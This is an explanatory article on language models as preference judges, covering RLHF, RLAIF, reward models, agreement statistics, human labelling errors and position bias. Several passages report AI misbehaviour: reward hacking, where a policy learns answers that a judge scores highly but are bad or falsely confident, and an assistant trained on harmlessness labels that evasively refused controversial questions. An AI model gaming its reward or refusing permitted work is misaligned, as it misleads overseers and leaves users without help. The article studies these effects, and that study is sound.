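# Language models as judges in place of human annotators: bias and truthfulness in preference labels

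## What is a preference label, and how does a language model produce one?

A preference label records a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of chat assistants collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them late in training to make a language model more likely to give the kind of answer that was preferred. At first they hired people, called annotators, to compare the answers. Now they often use a strong language model instead, which researchers call a judge. Judges are cheaper and faster than people, but their biases affect the labels and may pass to the model trained on them. It is also unclear how far a judge's choice reflects the truth of an answer rather than how good the answer looks.

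A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on example answers that people have written, and can train it further on comparisons between answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that qualities such as tone, safety and politeness are hard to specify as one correct answer, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

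### From two answers to a label

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on answers from 21 language models. One participant asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that as of its last update it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. Ramaphosa had succeeded Zuma in 2018. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. The label consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, and doesn't include a reason for the choice.

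Professional annotators usually do more than pick the better answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work of about 40 contractors hired to label data for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, after they did well on a screening test. For each prompt, an annotator saw four to nine answers, rated each one from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The annotator then ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield up to 6 preference labels and nine yield up to 36.

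Even after screening and training, two of these annotators agreed only 72.6% of the time. A method that learns from such labels therefore has to treat each one as noisy evidence.

### From labels to a trained model

The usual way to do this is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden numerical quality, its reward r, and that the chance of answer A winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

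P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If GPT-4's answer has a reward of 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the difference is 1 and GPT-4's answer should win about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would raise this to 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so labels can determine only the differences between rewards. The formula also assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences in people's expertise or values can bias the estimated rewards.

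Nobody observes r directly, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. They take a language model, remove the final layer that produces next-token probabilities, and put in one that outputs a single number. For each label they compute a loss, which training then tries to make small:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser)

If the reward model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 when the winner is ahead by 1 and rises to 1.31 when the winner is behind by 1, so training to reduce the loss pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other annotators. The annotators agreed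 with each other only a little more often.

The last step changes the assistant itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers do not maximise the score alone. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

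where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. A policy that is free to drift may end up producing answers that score highly and are bad, which researchers call reward hacking. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

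The label about South Africa affects the policy only through a reward model trained on it, and the label alone doesn't determine what the reward model learns. GPT-4's answer had the right name, but it was also longer and included a caveat, so the reward model could learn to reward any of these features. Only other pairs, in which the features don't all appear in the same answer, can determine which one it learns.

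*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to train the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. At the optimum of the objective above, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for it and the starting model's, plus a constant that cancels between two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore put this expression for the reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy to the labels.

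### Replacing the annotator with a judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge supplies the labels, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same because it doesn't depend on who made the comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at Anthropic and replaced only some of the human labels. A model produced the 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, while people supplied the 135,296 about helpfulness.

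A plain version of the labelling step comes from Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, who used Google's PaLM 2 models as judges of summaries and dialogue. Their prompt has four parts:

- a preamble with the instructions, which in the short version tells the model that it is an expert rater and should output 1 or 2 to indicate the better answer, and in the long version also defines criteria such as accuracy and coverage
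- optionally, a few worked examples, each with two answers and the right label
- the case at hand, meaning the text or conversation and the two answers, numbered 1 and 2
- an ending such as "Preferred Response=", which breaks off exactly where the label belongs

The ending turns the comparison into a next-token prediction. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and developers can read the logarithms of the probabilities for "1" and "2". Suppose GPT-4's answer about South Africa is number 1, and the judge gives log-probabilities of −0.5 for "1" and −1.2 for "2". The probabilities are e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 and e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30, with the remaining 0.09 on tokens that are not valid labels. Dividing each by their sum of 0.91 gives a label of about 0.67 for GPT-4's answer and 0.33 for the other. This calculation from log-probabilities is called softmax. Lee and colleagues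 did it for both orders of the two answers and averaged the results, because the order can affect the judge's preference.

A label of this kind is soft. A hard label would record 1 to 0 and discard the judge's uncertainty. With the soft label, the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is smallest when the two rewards differ by 0.7, which is the gap between the two log-probabilities. With a hard label, the loss has no minimum, because a larger difference always lowers it further. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones. They suspected this was because the judge was well calibrated, meaning that its choice was right about 67% of the time when it gave a probability of 0.67. That probability is one model's confidence, not the share of people who would choose the first answer.

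Many developers let the judge reason in writing before it chooses, a technique called chain of thought. This complicates soft labels because the reasoning typically ends by naming a winner, which pushes the probability of the matching token close to 1. To counter this, Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60, so a label of 0.99 became 0.60. Without the clamp, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

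### Scores and rubrics

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes judging as a function that takes one or more candidate answers and returns a score, a ranking or a selection. Three formats matter most for training.

A judge can pick the better of two answers, which is called pairwise choice, or give one answer a number, which is called single-answer scoring. For example, under a sample scoring prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge reasons step by step and then gives an integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Developers can turn two such scores into a preference label by preferring the answer with the higher score. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) explain that pairwise choice scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square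 of the number of candidates, but that single scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when developers change the judge. Either format can include a reference answer for the judge to treat as correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends one for factual tasks where the judge may not know the facts.

In rubric scoring, a person or another model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and the judge answers yes or no to each one. In *RubricArmor* (2026), the score is the share of criteria that the answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each criterion a weight, which is negative for things an answer should avoid. A rubric for the South Africa question might ask whether the answer names the right person, whether it notes that the information may be out of date, and whether it fits in one sentence. GPT-4's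 answer would score 2 out of 3 and the Zuma answer 1 out of 3. Like any other single score, the total doesn't show why an answer earned it, but a developer can look up which criteria produced it.

### Two routes from the judge to the policy

Once a judge can score answers, developers have to decide whether to keep the reward model. In what Lee and colleagues call canonical RLAIF, the judge labels a fixed set of pairs and a reward model learns from them. This is a form of distillation, in which a model that is smaller or takes less compute to run learns to reproduce another's outputs. The judge runs only before reinforcement learning starts, so it can be large and slow. But the reward model grows stale, because it learned from the starting model's answers and the policy's answers look less like those as training goes on.

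The alternative is to use the judge's score directly as the reward, without a reward model. Lee and colleagues prompted the judge for a score from 1 to 10 and averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.2, 8 a probability of 0.5 and 9 a probability of 0.3, the score is 8.1, which becomes about 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1. This avoids the problem of a stale reward model, but the judge has to run on every answer the policy writes during training. Running it need not cost much. *Autorubric* (2026) used rubric scores as the reward on 402 prompts with about seven criteria each, and the judge cost about 12 dollars for 50 training steps. However, training now optimises the policy directly against the judge's scores, so the policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly scores highly.

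### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

To find out whether a judge can stand in for annotators, researchers give both the same pairs and count how often they choose the same answer. This share is the agreement. For soft labels they first round to the nearer choice, so 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs:

| | Judge picks first answer | Judge picks second answer | Total |
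|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator picks first answer | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Annotator picks second answer | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Agreement is (45 + 30) / 100 = 75%. Some of that is luck. If the two chose independently, each keeping the same overall rates, they would both pick the first answer in 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of cases and both pick the second in 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, for a total of 51%. Cohen's kappa expresses how much of the remaining room the judge has covered:

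kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. If the annotator picks the first answer in 90 of 100 pairs and the judge always picks the first answer without reading anything, agreement is 90% but kappa is 0.

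Ties make raw agreement even harder to compare across studies. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human experts, mostly graduate students, on open-ended questions. When ties counted as a third possible verdict, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, against 33% for random choice. When ties were left out, agreement rose to 85%, against 50% for random choice. People usually quote the 85% figure, which is based on 859 of the original 1,343 votes. The discarded votes include cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, which are presumably among the harder ones. Under the same two rules, the experts agreed with each other 63% and 81% of the time, so GPT-4 agreed with an expert about as often as another expert did.

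### Three things a label may track

Agreement with annotators is a good measure of a judge if the label should record what the annotators chose. Whether it should depends on the label's purpose, and there are at least three possible purposes.

A preference label can represent what people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and that annotators may misread what the prompt's writer wanted. Such a label is correct if it matches the choice of the people whose preferences it represents, whatever their reasons.

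A label can also be judged against a written principle. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and put one, drawn at random, into each judge prompt. Under one of them, the judge decides which response is less harmful and chooses what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. By this standard, a label is correct if it applies the principle properly, even if most annotators would have chosen the other response.

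The third is what is true. For some tasks a program can check this without a judge, by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code. Liu and colleagues note that such checks exist only for answers that can be objectively verified, and that they usually capture a narrow part of an answer's quality.

In the PRISM pair, GPT-4's answer is better on all three targets. If the names were swapped, the short answer would read "Cyril Ramaphosa" and the long, careful one, which advises checking a recent source, would name Jacob Zuma. The short answer would then be labelled better for truth, and the long one would be labelled better under a principle that rewards admitting uncertainty. The preference label would depend on the annotator. Someone who knows South African politics would probably pick the short answer, while someone who doesn't might well be won over by the careful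 tone of the long one.

Real labels often mix the targets. The annotators for InstructGPT had to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness in a single ranking. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could give the same pair of answers opposite labels. A judge that agreed with 100% of the training labels would still favour a false answer wherever the annotators had found it more helpful.

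## Why use a model instead of human annotators?

Researchers usually replace human annotators with models to save money and time, but the first large experiment with model judges was also meant to give researchers more control over the labels. In earlier work at Anthropic, crowdworkers (people hired online for short tasks) compared answers to harmful requests. The assistant trained on their labels often refused to discuss controversial questions. According to *Constitutional AI*, this happened because the workers had rewarded evasive answers. They had been told to choose the more harmless answer, and a reply such as "I can't answer that" is completely harmless.

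Correcting this with human labels would have required new instructions and a new round of paid comparisons. With a judge, the researchers could edit a principle and run the labelling again. When their assistant became too harsh, for example, they rewrote some principles so the judge would avoid accusatory responses, and this seemed to help. The principles are also easier to inspect, because reading all 16 takes a few minutes and nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out what they jointly reward.

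The researchers were also thinking about models that outperform people, because people will struggle to check those models' answers without help. A model can provide that help only if its judgment improves along with its other abilities. To test this, they wrote 438 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and made the difference deliberately subtle in about half. On these pairs, they compared language models of different sizes with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Larger language models judged better, especially when they reasoned in writing first, and the trend suggested that those above 52 billion parameters would match the reward models.

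Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant, which was almost never evasive, to one trained on human labels for harm. However, this comparison favours the judge. The human labels came from workers who had to pick the more harmless answer, while the workers who tested the finished assistants were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The assistant trained on human labels was therefore tested against a standard it had not been trained on. Some of the improvement may come from better instructions, which human annotators could also have followed. The researchers also say their goal is to make human supervision more efficient, not to remove it.

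### The same pairs, labelled by people and by a judge

*Constitutional AI* mixed human and model labels, so it couldn't show whether a judge can replace annotators altogether. Lee and colleagues tested this on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they took pairs of responses that people had already labelled and had PaLM 2 Large label them again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the judge's, and used each to train a policy. The policies started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model. The baseline was the same small model after ordinary training on example answers.

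People then assessed about 2,000 sets of answers, three people per set. They ranked the answers in the summary and helpfulness tasks from best to worst, and marked each answer in the harmlessness task as harmful or harmless.

| Result | Policy trained on human labels | Policy trained on judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins over the baseline | 73% | 71% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
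| Helpful dialogue: wins over the baseline | 64% | 63% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless answers | 76% | 88% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 78% | 91% |

The small differences on summaries and helpful dialogue are not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, the policy trained on judge labels tied with the one trained on human labels, winning 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. On harmless dialogue, the policy trained on judge labels did significantly better, and both policies beat the baseline's 64%.

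The adjustment for length matters because both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, about 160 characters against 132, and people may rate a longer summary higher just because it contains more. Lee and colleagues estimated how often each policy would win if the summaries were equally long. The 71% win rate in summarisation fell to 59%, which cut the lead over an even split from 21 points to 9. More than half of the advantage disappeared with both human and model labels, so the drop isn't evidence against the model judge in particular. On a fourth dataset, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after the same correction.

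Policies also improved when the judge was no larger than the policy. To test whether the earlier results came from a large model passing its abilities on to a small one, Lee and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the same size as the policy, as the judge. It agreed with human labels 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for the large judge, but the policy trained with it still beat the baseline 68% of the time. After adjustment for length, it won 59% of the time, the same as the policy trained with the large judge. In helpful dialogue, they used the starting policy itself to score answers during training, and the resulting policy beat the starting policy 66% of the time.

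Reward models trained on human labels predicted new human choices more accurately than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks, including summaries (79.3% against 74.2%) and helpful dialogue (76.0% against 67.8%). This is partly because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. A reward model's accuracy is also a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy will be. When Lee and colleagues compared two labelling prompts, the reward model with 77.9% accuracy led to a worse policy than the one with 74.2%.

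The study did not test truthfulness separately. In the helpful task, the judge chose the "most helpful and honest response", so a single label covered both qualities, and nobody checked the answers against facts. Lee and colleagues did notice that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details when the policy trained on the model's labels didn't. One summary from the human-label policy gave the poster's age as 20, although the post didn't mention an age. But when people ranked 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing their source, there was no significant difference between the policies. Accuracy here meant fidelity to the post, which is easier to check than truth about the world. None of the tasks focused on mathematics, code or specialist knowledge, and Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and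 employment.

### The cost of a label

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of labelling one pair of summaries at GPT-4's prices in 2023. The prompt had 830 tokens, the judge wrote 61 tokens of reasoning, and they ran everything twice to show the answers in both orders:

2 × (830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000) ≈ $0.06

The estimate for human annotators uses the price of Google's labelling service, about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and two summaries had 304 words on average, so each comparison would cost $0.67 to label. At these rates, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summarisation dataset would cost about $62,000 with human annotators and $5,300 with the judge.

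The estimate leaves out the work of setting up a judge, but it also leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher pay of experts. It covers a task that an ordinary reader can do in a minute or two. If an annotator needed an hour to check a claim, the price gap would be much larger, but the judge's label might also be much less useful.

### How often do judges agree with people?

A cheap label from a model is useful only if it resembles the human label it replaces. The best-known evidence that it does comes from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on which GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from two anonymous models. GPT-4 agreed with the users in 87% of the cases without ties.

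These averages depend heavily on which answers are compared. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two answers came from models of similar strength, and nearly 100% of the time when one model was far stronger. Training pairs often come from a single policy, so their answers tend to be close in quality and the lower figure is probably more relevant. Lee and colleagues' judge reached 78% agreement on summaries, slightly above the 73–77% that earlier research had found between annotators, but they measured it only on pairs where the annotator had been very confident, which made the test easier.

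A broader test gave much worse results. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human judgments of qualities such as grammar, toxicity, coherence and factual consistency. The researchers gave 11 models more than 70,000 items, usually with the instructions the human annotators had received. GPT-4o, the best model overall, had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.28 when sorting items into categories. On graded judgments, its average rank correlation with people was 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

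The averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.84 on one test of instruction following, 0.01 on the safety of medical answers and −0.24 on a set of conversations rated for safety. The low scores partly reflect how the study handled refusals. When a model refused to judge, which happened most on sensitive topics, Bavaresco and colleagues replaced the missing answer with a random one. People also found the safety conversations hard, with a kappa of only 0.27 between individual raters and the group. But on chats about everyday topics, people reached 0.58 and GPT-4o only 0.05, so difficult data can't explain all the low scores.

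All the models in JUDGE-BENCH agreed with people better on human-written text than on machine-written text. This is a concern for training because preference labels are almost always about machine-written text. However, JUDGE-BENCH was not designed to test pairwise choice, so its results don't transfer directly to preference labels.

Bavaresco and colleagues also found that every model's graded judgments were closer to those of non-experts than to those of experts. A smaller study by Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, seems to contradict this. They gave 209 pairs of answers to trained in-house annotators, whom they called experts, and to annotators hired from the general public. The two groups agreed on 70% of the pairs. GPT-4 then labeled 85 pairs and agreed with the experts on 64% and with the outside annotators on 44%.

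Yan and colleagues chose mainly pairs on which the two human groups disagreed, where GPT-4 could match at most one group. Because the 85 pairs were not a random sample, comparing the 64% with the 70% doesn't support their view that judges are less consistent with experts than other people are. A fair reading is that GPT-4 sided with the trained annotators more often on disputed pairs.

A larger and more recent test came out the other way. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two experts labelled every pair. Three open-weight judges all agreed more often with the crowd:

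| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

The differences of 4 to 7 points are modest, but they go in the same direction for models from two companies, and Jha's sample is far larger than 85 pairs. The absolute figures look low partly because a tie counts as a third verdict. Human labels are not a firm standard here either, since the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Even when the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of pairs. A claim that a judge agrees with people 80% of the time is therefore incomplete without a description of those people.

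Other results from 2026 are also mixed. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators chose the same answer as a judge in 41 of 57 comparisons (72%), excluding 39 others in which the annotators called the answers equally good. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that judges were more lenient than people when deciding which facts about a user were relevant to a request. Judges accepted 40–60% of the facts, while three annotators accepted about 20%.

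### What goes wrong with human labels?

One argument for using model judges is that human labels are less reliable than they look. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic published for RLHF, with two students labeling each pair. The students chose the same option (first answer, second answer or no preference) 59% of the time (kappa 0.40). The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so some of this disagreement reflects different ideas of a good answer rather than carelessness.

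The students weren't very consistent with themselves either. At a different time, each student had rated the same answers one by one from 1 to 5. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the answer a student's ratings favoured matched the student's direct choice only 60% of the time. The pairs that caused strong disagreement also mostly differed between the two formats, so one can't simply remove a fixed set of hard cases.

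Disagreement among annotators is easier to see when more of them label each item. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, culture, expertise and the design of the labelling interface among the causes of variation, warns that an annotator's standards can drift over time, and recommends periodic checks.

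A model judge can be inconsistent, even though it doesn't get tired. Jha asked one judge for the same verdicts in two formats, a small structured record and a bare number, and the verdicts matched on only 47.2% of items. Judges also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared models' safety labels for answers in BeaverTails, a public dataset, and found that each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the items. Earlier research found even more disagreement among people on safety tasks.

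Collecting more labels can average out random errors of this kind, but not errors that all point in the same direction, which are therefore more serious. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for such errors in two experiments.

In the first, one group of crowdworkers gave each of 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Most of the texts were written by models. A separate group marked each text for ten kinds of error, and Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information supplied in the request lowered it much less, plausibly because a refusal is obvious at a glance while a false statement takes time to check.

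In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either with caution and uncertainty or with authority, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. They also checked 300 texts themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

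Overall scores also rose with perceived assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that people reward assertiveness itself, because better answers may also sound more confident. The researchers' own checks are not a neutral standard either. But the result on factual errors doesn't depend on the correlation, and it matters for training because a policy can get better labels by sounding sure if people notice fewer errors in confident answers. Hosking and colleagues saw a hint of this in Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF. It was more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality, although a single model is weak evidence.

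### Why doesn't agreement show that labels are correct?

Suppose an annotator labels 100 pairs in which one answer is true and the other false, and picks the true answer in 70 of them. A judge agrees with the annotator on 85 pairs, which matches GPT-4's agreement rate on MT-Bench. If the annotator was wrong on all 15 pairs where they differ, the judge picked the true answer in 85 pairs, but if the annotator was right on all 15, the judge picked it in only 55, barely better than chance. Agreement of 85% is therefore compatible with accuracy anywhere from 55% to 85%.

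A judge that was always right would agree with this annotator on only 70 pairs, so a developer who chose judges or prompts by their agreement with annotators would reject it in favor of the judge with 55 correct labels. The problem is worst where annotators are least reliable, such as on false statements made confidently.

High agreement would be better evidence of correctness if people and judges made their mistakes independently, but they may not. Zheng and colleagues attribute GPT-4's agreement with people partly to RLHF, which has often already shaped such models to match human preferences. A judge may therefore have learned people's liking for assertive answers along with their better judgments. Jha suggests a similar explanation for the three judges that leaned towards crowdworkers, who typically supply the preference data for open-weight models, but could not test it. Bavaresco and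 colleagues also warn that people and models may appear aligned only because similar biases affect both.

The same caution applies to agreement between judges. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with each other more than human annotators did, which could mean that the models are more reliable, or that they are less diverse and share the same errors. Telling which is true requires a standard independent of both the annotators and the judges, such as a known solution or a person who checks the claims against sources.

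In Lee and colleagues' study of RLAIF, people compared outputs from a policy trained on a judge's labels with outputs from one trained on human labels, and the two policies tied. This is good evidence that a judge's labels can produce summaries and dialogue that people like as much as those produced with human labels. But if people overlook false statements in confident answers, the same evaluation could show a tie between two policies that differ in truthfulness.

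### From UltraFeedback to current practice

Open-source developers adopted model judges quickly because few of them could pay for as many human labels as large companies could. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and drew four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored each of the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. These scores produced about 340,000 preference pairs, while the largest human-labelled dataset in their comparison had about 118,000.

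To make the scores more reliable, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 a written description of every score and had it rate all four answers together and give reasons. They also included stronger and weaker versions of the same models in the pool, so that a model family's style would not always go with good answers. They argue that such labels will also improve as judge models do, without the need to hire new annotators.

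A reward model trained only on these scores predicted human choices in four older datasets with an average accuracy of 66.8%. Adding human-labelled data raised this to 71.0%, but the added data came from the same sources as three of the four datasets. On the fourth, which was not in the training data, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The reward model seems to have learned more about the habits of particular groups of annotators than about quality in general.

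*Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open models from the Allen Institute for AI, adapted this method. GPT-4o rated four answers per prompt on the same four qualities. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random answer with a lower average became the rejected one. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 such pairs and the 70-billion-parameter model on 334,302. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), GPT-4o's labels for the smaller model cost about $10,000, or less than 4 cents per pair.

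Averaging the scores for different qualities can produce a label that favours an answer containing a false statement, even when the judge has given that answer a low score for truthfulness. For example, an answer that scores 2 for truthfulness and 5 for the other three qualities averages 4.25, so it beats an answer that scores 4 on all four.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* uses neither human annotators nor a model judge. It labels a small model's answers as preferred and an even smaller model's answers as rejected, assuming that the first will usually be better, and reports strong gains from training on these pairs.

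Some research projects in 2026 use model judges and others use human annotators. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to label 2,400 answers to legal questions. When three other models relabelled the answers, 91.7% of the preference pairs kept their direction and only 1.2% reversed, so the labels depended little on the choice of judge. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when an assistant should apply a user's stored preferences, tried model labels but went back to human annotators because the models were inconsistent on cases that depended on context. Three people labelled each case, and only the unanimous cases were kept. Other projects combine the two methods. For example, Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models, used human-verified labels to guide a model judge's labelling.

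These projects don't show who labels the data for the most widely used assistants. *Constitutional AI* noted in 2022 that the human labels behind such systems often remain private, and the problem persists even for models anyone can download. Jha had no record of where the three judges' preference data came from, and so could not test whether the judges had learned their preferences from crowdworkers.

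## Do the order and the look of the answers change the verdict?

The order in which a judge sees two answers can change which one it picks, an effect called position bias. To detect it, researchers give the judge the same pair twice and swap the answers the second time. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's choice of answer changes, and position consistency is the share on which it stays the same.

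A high flip rate alone doesn't prove position bias, because a judge that chose at random would flip on half of all pairs. The direction of the flips matters more. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs flip. If the judge picked the answer shown first both times in 10 of those pairs, and the answer shown second both times in the other 10, noise could explain the result. If it picked the answer shown first both times in 19 of them, it is favouring the first position.

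### Why close pairs flip

The Bradley-Terry model needs only one more term to describe position bias. Call A's true advantage q and the bonus for coming first b. Both are in log-odds, meaning the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's:

log-odds of A when it comes first = q + b

log-odds of A when it comes second = q − b

If A's true advantage over B is 0.5 and the bonus for coming first is 2, the biased judge will probably choose whichever answer comes first. An unbiased judge would choose A with probability sigmoid(0.5) = 0.62. The biased judge chooses A with probability sigmoid(2.5) = 0.92 when A comes first. When B comes first, that probability falls to sigmoid(−1.5) = 0.18, so B wins with probability 0.82.

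The same bonus does much less damage when one answer is clearly better:

| True advantage of A | A's chance when first | A's chance when second | Average of the two | Unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The likely winner changes with the order only when the bonus is larger than the true advantage. This fits earlier research, cited in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), that found position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between two answers but not on the difference in length. This is a problem for training data, where the two answers are often close in quality.

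### What swapping repairs and what it loses

Developers usually correct for order bias by having the model judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. They then have to combine the two verdicts.

Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities, which in the example gives (0.92 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.55. The average is above 0.5 only if A is truly better, because the bonus helps A in one order and B by the same amount in the other. But it understates the preference. A reward model fitted to a label of 0.55 learns a reward difference of about 0.21, when the true advantage is 0.5.

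Multiplying all the differences by a constant can't fix this. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaged probabilities generally don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose A has an advantage of 2 over B, and B has an advantage of 2 over C, so A has an advantage of 4 over C. The table's averages for advantages of 2 and 4 are 0.74 and 0.94, which correspond to log-odds of 1.05 and 2.74. Two steps of 1.05 add up to only 2.10, so no three rewards can match all three labels.

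Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids both problems. In the example, the average is (2.5 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.5, the true advantage, and half the difference is (2.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 2, the bonus. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that two orders are enough to separate quality from position in this way. They can't be separated with only one order, because log-odds of 2.5 could equally come from a large advantage and a small bonus.

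This needs the judge's probabilities, but many judges return only a letter. Zhang et al. and Cai et al. therefore estimate the bonus from ordinary verdicts on many pairs. Both simplify by assuming that a judge's bonus is the same for every pair, although order sensitivity also varies between tasks.

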